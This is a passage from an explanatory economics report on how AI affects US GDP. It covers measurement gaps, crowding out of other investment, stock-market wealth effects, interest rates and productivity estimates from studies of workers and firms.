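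Missed AI output is unlikely to have hidden a full percentage point of growth. An undercount lowers measured growth only when it gets bigger, since a constant one lowers the level of GDP without changing how fast it rises. For true growth to be 3 percent when measured growth is 2, the output that BEA misses would have to increase by about $300 billion every year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the whole AI economy grew by $148 billion in 2025, before adjusting for quality, and most of that is already in GDP. Goldman's gap of 0.2 percentage points a year is a fifth of the one-point difference.

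Korinek and McKelvey accept the earlier findings and do not claim that the undercount is large today, but they argue that AI could be different later. Better chips and free websites still needed people to use them, which limited how much they could add to output. That limit would weaken if AI did whole jobs by itself. But in that case, they expect buyers to compare the price of AI with wages instead of with last year's models, so its price would fall more slowly and more of its output would appear in ordinary GDP.

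A gap of 0.2 points still matters for the narrower question of how much AI added to growth, because it is as large as some of the estimates. It would raise Goldman's "basically zero" for 2025 to a small positive number, but it would not make the 92 percent claim correct.

### What statisticians propose

BEA could build a satellite account for AI, which is a separate set of tables that regroups parts of GDP around a theme. Its satellite account for the digital economy put that sector at 10 percent of GDP in 2022. Highfill and colleagues suggest starting with chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and research. BEA would then have to estimate the AI share of each, which is hard to do with existing data. Its detailed tables have no product that consists only of AI, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blades for woodworking.

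The missing shares could come from company filings, private market data or new survey questions. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026), the same economists wrote that new government data collection would take many years. A satellite account would show the size of AI production and the industries involved, but it would not by itself raise measured GDP.

Coyle and Poquiz want agencies to collect data on what companies spend on AI services, since most surveys ask only whether a company uses AI. They also want time-use surveys and records of which tasks workers do with AI. The Brookings article proposes an index of AI use compiled from the token counts that AI companies already keep for billing.

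The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard most countries follow, lists AI as a separate type of software and recognizes data as an asset. It also counts some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the customer, but not the pay-per-use access through which most companies buy AI. Countries will adopt the revision over the next few years. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*, Coyle called the change "very incremental."

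Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, replies that a separate category for AI software is already "next to useless" because companies build AI into existing products such as Google Search and Microsoft Office. Corrado, one of Bontadini's co-authors, thinks economists can infer AI's effects from existing data on software investment and productivity, provided the prices are right.

Bontadini and colleagues therefore focus on prices and suggest a different method for each kind of software. BEA's current price index can continue to cover traditional programs. For AI features added to older products, statisticians could compare the price of the same product with and without them, as they can with Microsoft's products because it charges separately for its Copilot assistant. They could divide an AI model's price by its capability score, and measure the price of AI agents, which carry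 out tasks on their own, per completed task. Private organizations such as Epoch AI produce the capability scores, and statistical agencies would have to agree on how to calculate and update them before using them in GDP.

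## Would the economy have grown more slowly without the AI boom?

The US economy would probably have grown more slowly without the AI boom, but only by a few tenths of a percentage point a year. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the boom, so every answer depends on guesses about what shareholders, lenders, builders and the Federal Reserve would have done instead.

### What an accounting contribution leaves out

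To find the effect of the AI boom, an economist has to compare what people bought with what they would have bought otherwise.

Suppose a data center owner in Ohio pays American electricians $10 million. If the electricians would otherwise have been out of work, US output is $10 million higher. If they came from a hospital project that the hospital then postponed, output is unchanged, because hospital construction falls by as much as data center construction rises. An analyst who adds up only AI-related categories gets the same contribution in both cases.

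Krugman (2026) explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* that the second case is typical when the economy is near full employment. Few savings or workers are idle, so a surge of spending in one place raises interest rates and reduces spending elsewhere. In a slump, extra spending can instead strengthen the economy and lead other businesses to invest more because they have more customers.

By late 2026 the country had few idle workers. The four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was 197,000, the lowest since 1969 (Lichtenberg 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*). It is less clear that workers were scarce in 2025, because job creation had slowed. The boom therefore probably displaced more of other economic activity in 2026 than in 2025.

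Building servers abroad doesn't take American workers away from other work, so imported servers can displace American production only indirectly, mostly because buyers need money to pay for them. Since servers are about two-thirds of the cost of a data center, the boom competes for American workers and materials much less than its total cost suggests.

A rough formula for the effect is:

effect on growth = net contribution + extra spending that the boom causes elsewhere − spending that it displaces

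Estimates for 2025 that clearly subtract imports put AI investment's net contribution to growth at about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. The investment also leads to extra spending elsewhere, including by workers such as electricians in Ohio who spend their wages, but economists have paid most attention to the wealth effect.

### How much the stock market added to consumption

Between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026, the S&P 500 index rose 90 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 130 percent, according to Knightley. A French central bank note, *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), describes three ways such gains raise spending. Households expect to have more money in the long run, can borrow more easily, and feel less need to save for emergencies.

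This extra spending counts as ordinary consumption, so it comes on top of the net contribution.

Household financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in three and a half years. In an estimate for ING, Knightley assumes that households spend an extra 1.5 cents for each extra dollar of assets. On that assumption, the $33 trillion gain produces about $500 billion of additional spending, or about $144 billion a year, which adds roughly 0.45 percentage points to annual GDP growth.

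Knightley's $500 billion of "cumulative extra spending" could be an annual amount or a total for the whole period. Economists usually define the cents-per-dollar figure as extra spending per year. On that definition, households now spend $500 billion a year more than they would have with their 2022 wealth, and growth was about 0.45 percentage points higher each year while that gap grew. If the $500 billion were a total, annual spending would be only $144 billion higher, and the average boost to growth would be little more than 0.1 points a year.

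The calculation also attributes the entire rise in financial assets to AI. That is too much, because the $142 trillion includes households' bank deposits, bonds and new savings. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, puts household wealth in corporate shares at about $40 trillion. If those shares rose in line with the S&P 500, the gain was about $19 trillion. At 1.5 cents per dollar, that adds about 0.25 points a year to growth instead of 0.45. Bivens's figure may leave out shares that households own through pension funds, but some of the rise in share prices would have happened without AI.

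The 1.5 cents is an assumption too. Knightley bases it on a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, which estimated that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and everyone else spends about 7.5 cents. The average therefore depends on who gets the gains. If gains were spread like total wealth, 72 percent would go to the top fifth and the average would be about 2.7 cents. But the top fifth own about 87 percent of company shares, according to an estimate from RBC Economics in Gregory (2026), *Stock Gains Now Drive Twice as Much Spending*. That share gives an average of about 1.7 cents, so Knightley's figure looks reasonable for a stock market boom.

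Other economists think the response is much stronger. Gregory reports that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, puts it at about 5 cents for each dollar of stock gains, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. At 5 cents, a $19 trillion gain would have added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), an Atlanta Fed paper, also finds that the response has strengthened over time. Knightley expects it to have weakened, because wealth has become more concentrated among people who spend little of it. This disagreement is unresolved, and it affects the estimated size of the wealth effect more than the exact rise in share prices does.

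Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related wealth alone added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the year to October 2026, equal to 0.25 percent of GDP, according to *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Knightley's calculation gives a similar result when only share gains are counted.

Bigot and Espic estimate a larger effect, but for wealth of every kind. Using US data from 1990 to 2019, they model quarterly growth in consumer spending based on household income, government benefits, credit, unemployment and the S&P 500, and allow for spending's tendency to return to a long-run relationship with income and wealth. They separate the wealth of the richest 20 percent of households from everyone else's, because the rich spend less of each extra dollar. Applying the model to 2025, they attribute around half of that year's 2.1 percent growth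 in consumption to rising wealth, which is equivalent to about 0.7 points of GDP growth. Some of the wealth would have existed without AI, and they assume that households still respond to wealth as they did before the pandemic.

| Estimate | Period | Which wealth | Points of GDP growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightley | Late 2022 to mid-2026 | All household financial assets | about 0.45 |
| Knightley's method, shares only | Late 2022 to mid-2026 | $19 trillion of share gains | about 0.25 |
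| Goldman Sachs | Year to October 2026 | AI-related | 0.25 |
| Bigot and Espic | 2025 | All household wealth | about 0.7 |

Wage growth alone does not easily explain recent consumer spending. Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, calculates that total wages rose only 0.6 percent after inflation over the year to 2026 Q3, while consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent rate in the quarter. Baker concludes that some people were saving less and that richer households were probably spending their stock gains. Fiscal stimulus earlier in the year also boosted consumer spending, and Goldman Sachs economists expect spending to slow as that boost fades.

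Like investment, wealth adds to growth only while it is rising. Household net worth grew 5 percent after inflation in 2025, according to Chinn in Econbrowser. Chinn calculates from Bigot and Espic's result that flat real wealth in 2026 would slow consumption growth by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point. A fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 between June and December would keep wealth flat. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Goldman already expected the AI wealth effect to shrink over the next year, and to shrink faster if those shares kept falling.

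Households also buy AI services directly, but this spending is still too small to matter much for growth. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. With about 130 million households, that comes to roughly $1 billion a year in an economy of more than $30 trillion.

### Higher interest rates

Economists who think the boom has crowded out other spending usually point first to interest rates. The rate on 10-year US government bonds, which mortgage rates tend to follow, rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Krugman argues that the AI boom is the main reason.

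The increase hurts some borrowers far more than others. Krugman points out that borrowing costs matter much less for AI chips, which lose their value quickly, than for buildings that last for decades. If the interest rate rises from 6.3 to 7.3 percent, the monthly payment rises by about 11 percent on a 30-year loan but only about 2 percent on a four-year loan. An AI company can therefore keep buying chips at interest rates that deter home buyers and office developers.

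Baker says most economists attribute the bulk of the rise in long-term interest rates to AI spending, but he is not sure they are right. Investors may instead have concluded that the Federal Reserve will keep its short-term rate higher in the near future, which would raise long-term rates even if AI companies borrowed nothing. In *What's driving the bond market sell-off?*, the economist Brooks gives a similar explanation. He writes that long-term rates had barely moved even though investors expected central banks to raise rates, then rose to reflect those expectations as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route, dragged on.

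Hatzius takes a position between these two. Lichtenberg reports that long-term rates have risen by about one percentage point on average across developed countries since early 2026, and that Hatzius partly blames large government deficits and "AI-linked borrowing." Hatzius estimates that the increase will take a cumulative 0.6 percent off GDP if it lasts. Goldman does not say how much of the increase is due to AI. If a third is, AI's share of the loss would be 0.2 percent of GDP; if two-thirds is, it would be 0.4 percent.

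The rise in interest rates across many countries fits the oil explanation, since an oil shock affects all of them. It does not rule out AI as a cause, because investors move money between countries, so heavy borrowing by American companies can raise rates abroad.

Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI borrowing caused weak investment in 2025. Most of the increase in mortgage rates came in the two months before Baker wrote at the end of October 2026, but five of the six falls in housing investment since the start of 2025 had come by the first quarter of 2026. The later increase in rates cannot explain those five falls. AI could still have contributed to them by keeping rates from dropping, but that is harder to check.

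### Competition for power, workers and chips

The boom can also displace other activity without any change in interest rates, by using up resources that other businesses need. Baker thinks this is now the more important channel.

Electricity was an early concern. In August 2025 the economist Neil Dutta told Fortune (2025) that there was "a bit of crowding out" from AI. Data centers were straining the power grid, and some utilities were raising prices to pay for upgrades. Higher bills leave households and factories with less to spend on other things, but new power plants add to investment.

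Baker cites widespread reports that businesses in some regions cannot find construction workers, and adds that the deportation of many workers has worsened the shortage. Investment in buildings other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Krugman uses a chart by the financier Steve Rattner to make the same point about housing, offices and factories.

Data centers probably did not take enough workers to cause most of that fall. J.P. Morgan put data center construction at an annual rate of $40 billion in mid-2025, about 2 percent of the roughly $2 trillion a year spent on all US construction. An industry of that size can cause serious shortages of electricians near a large project, but it cannot have absorbed a large part of the national construction workforce. Its share has grown since then, so the argument that data centers drew workers away from other construction is stronger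 for 2026.

Chips show the clearest price increase. Computer prices rose at a 13.1 percent annualized rate in 2026 Q3 after decades of decline. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, finds that AI demand has been pushing prices up for two years and that higher chip costs are now reaching consumer electronics prices. Krugman adds that expensive memory chips are hurting carmakers and computer manufacturers.

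Higher chip prices hurt buyers, but their effect on US GDP is smaller. If a school district in Iowa postpones buying 500 laptops because they cost too much, the United States imports 500 fewer laptops and American production hardly changes. GDP does fall if a chip shortage idles a car plant in Michigan. Displaced spending therefore matters most for GDP when it would have gone to things made in America, above all buildings but also equipment from American factories.

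### What else held back investment

The strongest evidence for crowding out is that other investment fell while AI investment grew. According to Knightley, business investment other than computers and software was lower than a year earlier in six consecutive quarters, from the end of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026. Knightley thinks technology spending "appears to have effectively cannibalised" it. Oliver Allen of Pantheon told Fortune (2026) that investment in equipment other than computers and communications gear fell 17 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and called the decline "worryingly broad-based." A press column quoted by the blog The Dangerous Economist (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026, investment fell in housing, in offices and factories, and in trucks and aircraft, while spending on technology equipment rose 43 percent.

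Two trends moving in opposite directions do not show that one caused the other. Other investment had several reasons to fall:

- The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act had provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing and research. Knightley attributes the later fall in technology construction outside data centers to the end of that money.
- House prices had soared after the pandemic and mortgage rates were already high, which made homes unaffordable for many buyers before AI borrowing became an issue.
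- Tariffs raised costs in 2025. Michael Gapen, chief economist at Morgan Stanley, argued that companies at first absorbed those costs and accepted lower profits, according to Lichtenberg. That would have left them with less money to invest.
- Companies did not know what trade policy would be. SIEPR (2026), Stanford University's economic policy institute, describes the economy in 2025 as "fraught with uncertainty," and a factory is a bad thing to commit to when nobody knows which tariffs will apply to its supplies.

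Tariffs probably explain a good part of the weakness in 2025, because they began just as investment outside AI was falling and applied directly to equipment and building materials. None of the sources separates their effect from AI's.

The third quarter of 2026 also fits the crowding-out argument poorly. Investment in industrial equipment grew at a 24.7 percent rate, according to Lichtenberg, when fast-growing AI investment and rising interest rates should have hurt other investment. Some of that growth was probably electrical equipment for data centers. But consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at a 5.8 percent rate, according to BEA's November release, and that growth is hard to reconcile with a boom that takes resources from the rest of the economy.

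Housing remained weak, with home building falling at a 3.3 percent rate. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centers had squeezed out home building, but gave no evidence for the link. The mortgage rate was 7.32 percent in late October. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management noted that this is slightly below the 50-year average of 7.68 percent, although a gauge of visits by prospective home buyers was at its lowest in almost 15 years. The economist James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), expects housing to suffer most if the Federal Reserve raises rates further.

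Housing is about 4 percent of GDP, so a 3.3 percent fall takes about 0.13 points off growth. In the first half of 2025, housing and business structures together subtracted an average of 0.3 points, according to figures BEA published that September. If AI caused a third of that reduction, it lowered growth by 0.1 points, and even if it caused all of it, by 0.3 points. The effect could be larger if housing and other construction would have grown without the boom, or if AI also reduced equipment investment.

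Krugman finds that the technology boom of the 1990s did not crowd out other investment, which rose as a share of GDP. Foreign investors sent large amounts of money to the United States then, which paid for the boom without taking savings from other American borrowers. Krugman sees no such inflow now.

That contrast may be too strong. A country that imports more than it exports has to borrow from foreigners or sell them assets to cover the difference. Waugh estimated that AI-related trade added about $194 billion to the 2025 goods deficit, so foreigners must have provided about that much more money. According to Baker, the inflation-adjusted trade deficit was close to its record by the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of imports of chips and related products. Foreigners therefore seem to be financing a large part of the hardware they sell, which leaves more American savings for other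 borrowers.

### Furman's view of growth without the boom

In the post with the 92 percent figure, quoted by Lichtenberg, Furman also wrote that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. Furman guessed "in very rough terms" that that extra growth might have offset about half of what the boom added.

The July 2025 figures put growth in the first half of the year at about 1.3 percent, with Furman's categories contributing about 1.2 points. If other industries would have made up half of that contribution without the boom, growth would have been about 0.7 percent. BEA's latest figures put growth in that half-year at about 2 percent, and subtracting the same 0.6 points gives about 1.4 percent. On either set of figures, growth would have been slower without the boom, but not close to zero.

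After subtracting imports, the Bank of Italy economists found an average contribution of about 0.45 points in those two quarters, and the Federal Reserve economists found about 0.75. If the boom displaced 0.6 points of other growth, its net effect was between −0.15 and +0.15 points, or 0.1 to 0.4 after adding Goldman's 0.25 points for the wealth effect.

Furman's estimate of half may also be too high. He did not publish a model, and the servers, which account for most of the cost, did not take workers or materials from other American industries. Long-term interest rates had not yet risen in early 2025. On the other hand, most of the evidence on chip prices came out after his post and would now strengthen his argument.

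Krugman's position has changed more. He earlier credited the boom with most or possibly all of recent growth, but in October 2026 he wrote that AI is crowding out "everything else." If he is right, the boom mostly rearranges American spending and adds much less to the total.

### What optimism does to demand and prices

Furman and Krugman treat the boom as spending that competes with other spending. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), by the economists Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, instead examines what happens when people merely expect AI to make the economy more productive.

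They use a computer model of the US economy in which households work, spend and save, companies hire and invest, and the central bank sets interest rates. In the experiment, everyone learns that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. Households start spending some of their expected future income right away, and companies invest a little more to prepare. Output grows faster and inflation rises because demand increases before productivity does. The central bank responds by raising interest rates.

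The economists then compare several outcomes:

- If the productivity gains arrive, the economy can produce more. Inflation falls back toward the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, interest rates come down and investment keeps growing strongly.
- If the gains never arrive, output and investment growth drop abruptly and the wealth effect reverses. Inflation stays high for a while, so the Federal Reserve keeps rates up even though the economy is weak.
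- If the Federal Reserve leaves interest rates alone throughout, the first jump in output and inflation is much larger, and inflation stays above target even after the gains arrive.

In the model, optimism alone is enough to raise growth in the short run, which supports the view that AI did so. The model also suggests that the effect would be smaller than the wealth estimates imply, because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to hold back demand, and this reduces spending even by home buyers who own no AI shares. Without the boom, the Fed would probably have set lower rates, and other spending would have filled part of the gap. Rate changes take time to work, so they offset only part of the effect in any one year.

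Inflation data are inconclusive on whether this is happening. Consumer prices excluding food and energy rose 3.12 percent in the year to September 2026, which is above target. Goldman prefers a measure that leaves out the most extreme price changes, and estimates it at 2.27 percent. Tariffs and oil prices are also pushing costs up, so AI is at most one cause among several.

The model does not estimate the size of the effect either. Its four-quarter delay is arbitrary, and companies may need years to put AI to use. Companies in the model increase investment only modestly, whereas actual AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it abroad. The economists also warn that productivity in the model does not depend on interest rates, although higher rates could slow the adoption of AI.

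### The likely size of the effect

The table combines the estimates for a typical recent year, in percentage points of GDP growth. The net contribution row uses the 2025 range, and the other two rows use ranges from the calculations above.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net contribution | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Wealth effect | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Displaced spending | −0.45 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
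| Effect on growth | −0.15 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

The largest figure for displaced spending is an inference from Goldman's August report. Rindels and Mericle estimated that AI would add 0.3 points to growth in 2026, counting output that BEA misses, and 0.1 points after including indirect effects. If they assumed a wealth effect of about 0.25 points, as Goldman did in October, they must also have assumed that the boom would displace about 0.45 points of other growth. The smallest figure is based on the assumption that AI caused only a third of the fall in housing and business structures.

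The low and high columns would be right only if every estimate erred in the same direction, which is unlikely. At the middle value of 0.3 points, an economy growing 2.1 percent a year would have grown about 1.8 percent without the boom, which is noticeably slower but not near recession. Using Oxford's higher figure for the wealth effect would raise the 0.3-point estimate, and assuming that the Federal Reserve offsets most extra demand would lower it toward zero.

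The effect could turn negative in 2027. Goldman expects AI investment to grow more slowly relative to GDP, the wealth effect to fade, and the drag from higher interest rates to build. Hatzius expects those rates to lower GDP by 0.6 percent. If AI is responsible for half of that, the resulting 0.3 percent loss alone would be slightly larger than the whole wealth effect of the past year.

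## How large a productivity gain do studies of workers and firms imply?

Studies of workers and firms imply that by mid-2026 the use of AI had raised US productivity by 0.3 to 1.5 percent in total. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, that is roughly 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. The low figure comes from executives, and the high one from workers' reports of the time they save. Forecasts for the next decade differ even more, from less than 0.1 to 1.8 points a year.

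Productivity gains from AI come from using it, not from building data centers. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. A bakery that buys a second oven may raise its labor productivity, but its TFP rises only if it gets more bread out of the same ovens and hours.

### Acemoglu's calculation

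Economists can't observe the same economy both with and without AI, so they estimate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. If AI cuts costs by 20 percent on tasks that account for 10 percent of GDP, the country can produce about 2 percent more with the same workers and equipment. This method is a version of Hulten's theorem, from 1978, and works well as long as the savings are small.

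The best-known low estimate is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It takes five steps:

1. AI could do or speed up tasks that account for about 20 percent of US wages.
2. Over ten years, using AI would pay off for only 23 percent of those tasks. For the rest, it would cost more than it saves. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of all work.
3. AI cuts the labor cost of a task by 27 percent.
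4. Labor is only 53.5 percent of the cost of producing things in the industries concerned, so the total cost of a task falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent.
5. The gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year.

In an economy of $31.5 trillion, 0.66 percent is about $210 billion a year by the end of the decade.

The 27 percent is the average of two results. In an online experiment, professionals with ChatGPT wrote short documents such as press releases 40 percent faster than those without it. At a customer service provider, workers with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14 percent faster.

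Acemoglu thinks 0.66 percent is probably too high, because both studies looked at work with a clear measure of success. AI should help less with diagnosing a patient or advising a client. If AI saves only 7 percent of the labor on such tasks, the total gain falls to 0.53 percent. In the main calculation, GDP would rise by 0.93 to 1.16 percent, somewhat more than TFP, because companies add equipment as productivity improves. The estimate leaves out any effect of AI on scientific research.

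### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get a gain ten times as large. Their main estimate is 6.8 percent over ten years (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57), or 0.68 percentage points a year.

The 60 percent figure comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities that jobs require, whereas studies of individual tasks find that AI could help with about 20 percent of work. The 50 percent figure is based on the assumption that computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, which would make AI worth using on more tasks. The 40 percent figure includes results from an experiment in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu left this experiment out of the main estimate because the task was unusually well suited to the tool.

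This table shows what happens to Acemoglu's result when the inputs change:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Smaller savings on hard tasks | 0.53 |
| Coding experiment included in the average saving | 0.89 |
| AI pays off for 50 percent of the tasks it could help with | 1.4 |
| AI could help with 60 percent of work | 2.0 |
| All of Aghion and Bunel's inputs | 6.8 |

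Aghion and Bunel's estimate depends most on the share of work that AI could help with, which is also their most doubtful figure. AI may have abilities that a job requires and still not be able to cut that job's labor costs by 40 percent. Their estimates of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points, which includes Acemoglu's estimate. As a historical check, they calculated that AI would add about 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital technology wave in the United States, and about 1.3 if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe.

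The highest estimate comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It used records of what people do with Claude to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude, and people probably bring it the tasks it is good at, so the records may exaggerate the saving on work in general.

Errors in applying the formula can also inflate the estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI raised efficiency on consulting, data analysis and management tasks by roughly three times Acemoglu's 27 percent. The paper estimates an economy-wide gain of about 20 percent over ten years by multiplying a 19.9 percent share of tasks by a projected productivity gain of 175.1 percent and a labor share of 57 percent.

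That calculation omits the step that removes tasks for which AI costs more than it saves. It also treats a 175 percent gain in productivity as a 175 percent saving, but a saving can't exceed the whole cost of a task. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same work. Using 64 percent as the saving gives a gain of about 7 percent, and restoring the omitted step with Acemoglu's 23 percent reduces it to about 1.7 percent.

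### How many people and firms use AI

Acemoglu expected slow adoption, partly because less than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. Surveys now show much wider use, but they disagree about how wide:

| Source of data | Period | Who counts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | September–October 2026 | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6 |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | Same, with large firms counting for more | 32 |
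| Household survey | 2026 Q2 | Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2 |
| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | Workers whose firms use software that generates text | 54 |
| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | Workers whose firms use any kind of AI | 78 |

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. The 24.6 percent figure, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the survey data by the consultant Kent Applied. The employment-weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper.

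According to Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, most of the disagreement among surveys of AI use comes from whom they count. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 210. If only the big firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it, surveys could correctly find that 10 percent of firms use AI, that 70 percent of workers have an employer that does, or that 23 percent of workers use it themselves.

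The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services," and about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes that September. It then asked about "any of its business functions," and by February 2026 the figure was around 30 percent. By October it was 40.7 percent (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Most of the first increase came from the new wording, and the second was real growth. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence," so later results may not be comparable either.

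Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that some people who answer for a business do not know whether it uses AI. Payment records avoid both problems, and they show that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But the records come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical American firms.

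### How many hours workers save

Productivity gains depend more on hours of use than on the number of users. In the Atlanta Fed survey, 35 percent of executives said they used AI for no more than an hour a week.

The best source on hours is the quarterly household survey by economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which asks a nationally representative sample of adults under 65 how much they use generative AI at work and how much time it saves them. By the second quarter of 2026, workers were using generative AI during 6.3 percent of all working hours and saving 2.2 percent of hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* In the third quarter of 2024, those shares were 4.1 and 1.6 percent.

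In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), published by the St. Louis Fed, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their work hours. The economists entered these savings, along with hours and wages, into a standard model of production and estimated a productivity gain of 1.1 percent for the whole workforce, including nonusers.

They have not published an updated estimate, but multiplying the 2.2 percent of hours saved by a labor share of 57 percent gives a productivity gain of roughly 1.25 percent. If the gain has grown since 2024 in proportion to hours saved, it is about 1.5 percent. Both figures are totals since generative AI arrived, and much of the gain had accumulated by late 2024. The increase in hours saved since then would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

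These estimates assume that workers correctly judge how long a task would have taken without AI and that they use the saved time to produce more.

Heavier use of generative AI may save less time per hour of use, so doubling use may not double the gain. In information services, workers used generative AI during 14 percent of their hours and saved 2.6 percent of their hours, or about 11 minutes per hour of use. In leisure, accommodation and other services, they used it during 2.3 percent of their hours and saved 0.6 percent, or about 16 minutes per hour of use.

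### Which of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date

Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of work after ten years, but workers were already using generative AI during 6.3 percent of their hours in 2026, two years later. The two measures differ because Acemoglu's share covers only tasks where AI saves money, while some current use may be experimentation.

The estimate that AI pays off for 23 percent of tasks is also out of date. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and assumes that costs stay constant. Acemoglu calculated that a 10 percent annual fall in costs, which he considered "quite aggressive", would raise the share to at most 30 percent. Korinek and McKelvey later found that the cost of a comparable language model answer fell by about 94 percent a year. Firms also have to pay to set up the software, prepare data and check the results, and those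 costs have probably fallen much less, but 23 percent still looks too low. In the study's own projections, the share reaches about 50 percent if costs fall 22 percent a year and 80 percent if they halve each year. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, those shares give TFP gains of 1.4 and 2.3 percent over ten years.

The 27 percent saving is close to what workers report. They spent 6.3 percent of their hours using AI and saved 2.2 percent. If the same work would have taken 8.5 percent of their hours without AI, the saving on it is 2.2 ÷ 8.5, or 26 percent. Acemoglu's figure comes from tools released by early 2023, though, and newer models can do more. The efficiency gain measured in the consulting and management experiment corresponds to about 45 percent less time, and with that saving Acemoglu's formula gives 1.1 percent.

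### What experiments on workers find

Experiments are more reliable than surveys because researchers can compare workers who have AI with similar workers who do not, but each experiment covers only one kind of work.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that gave customer service agents an AI assistant. Agents worked faster and customers rated them higher. But customers were no less likely to get in touch again, which the researchers use as an objective test of whether the agent had solved the problem. A company that looked only at speed and ratings would miss that its agents were resolving no more problems at the first attempt.

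The assistant helped weaker agents most, which narrowed the gap in ratings, but it disrupted the work of some top performers. Similarly, in the earlier customer service study that Acemoglu used, the average worker became about 14 percent faster, but the best fifth did not improve. Aghion and Bunel point out that the average gain in that study reached about 25 percent after three months, so short experiments can also understate the benefit.

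### What executives report

Executives see much smaller gains than workers do. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the US executives, 91 percent said AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, as did 89 percent across all four countries.

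The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a large decrease in productivity to a large increase. Yotzov and colleagues counted an increase of less than 5 percent as 2.5 percent, and anything larger as 7.5 percent. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29 percent over three years, and the figure for American firms was similar. The American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3 percent over the next three years, or about 0.75 percentage points a year.

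The multiple-choice format probably hides small gains. An executive whose staff produce 1 percent more than they did three years ago may not notice the gain or may not credit it to AI. If half of the American firms that reported no effect had gained 1 percent, the average would be about 0.7 percent instead of just under 0.3.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find larger gains in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Near the end of 2025 they surveyed 734 American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. The median firm had 118 employees. When asked which roles AI had improved or would improve, 536 executives named at least one.

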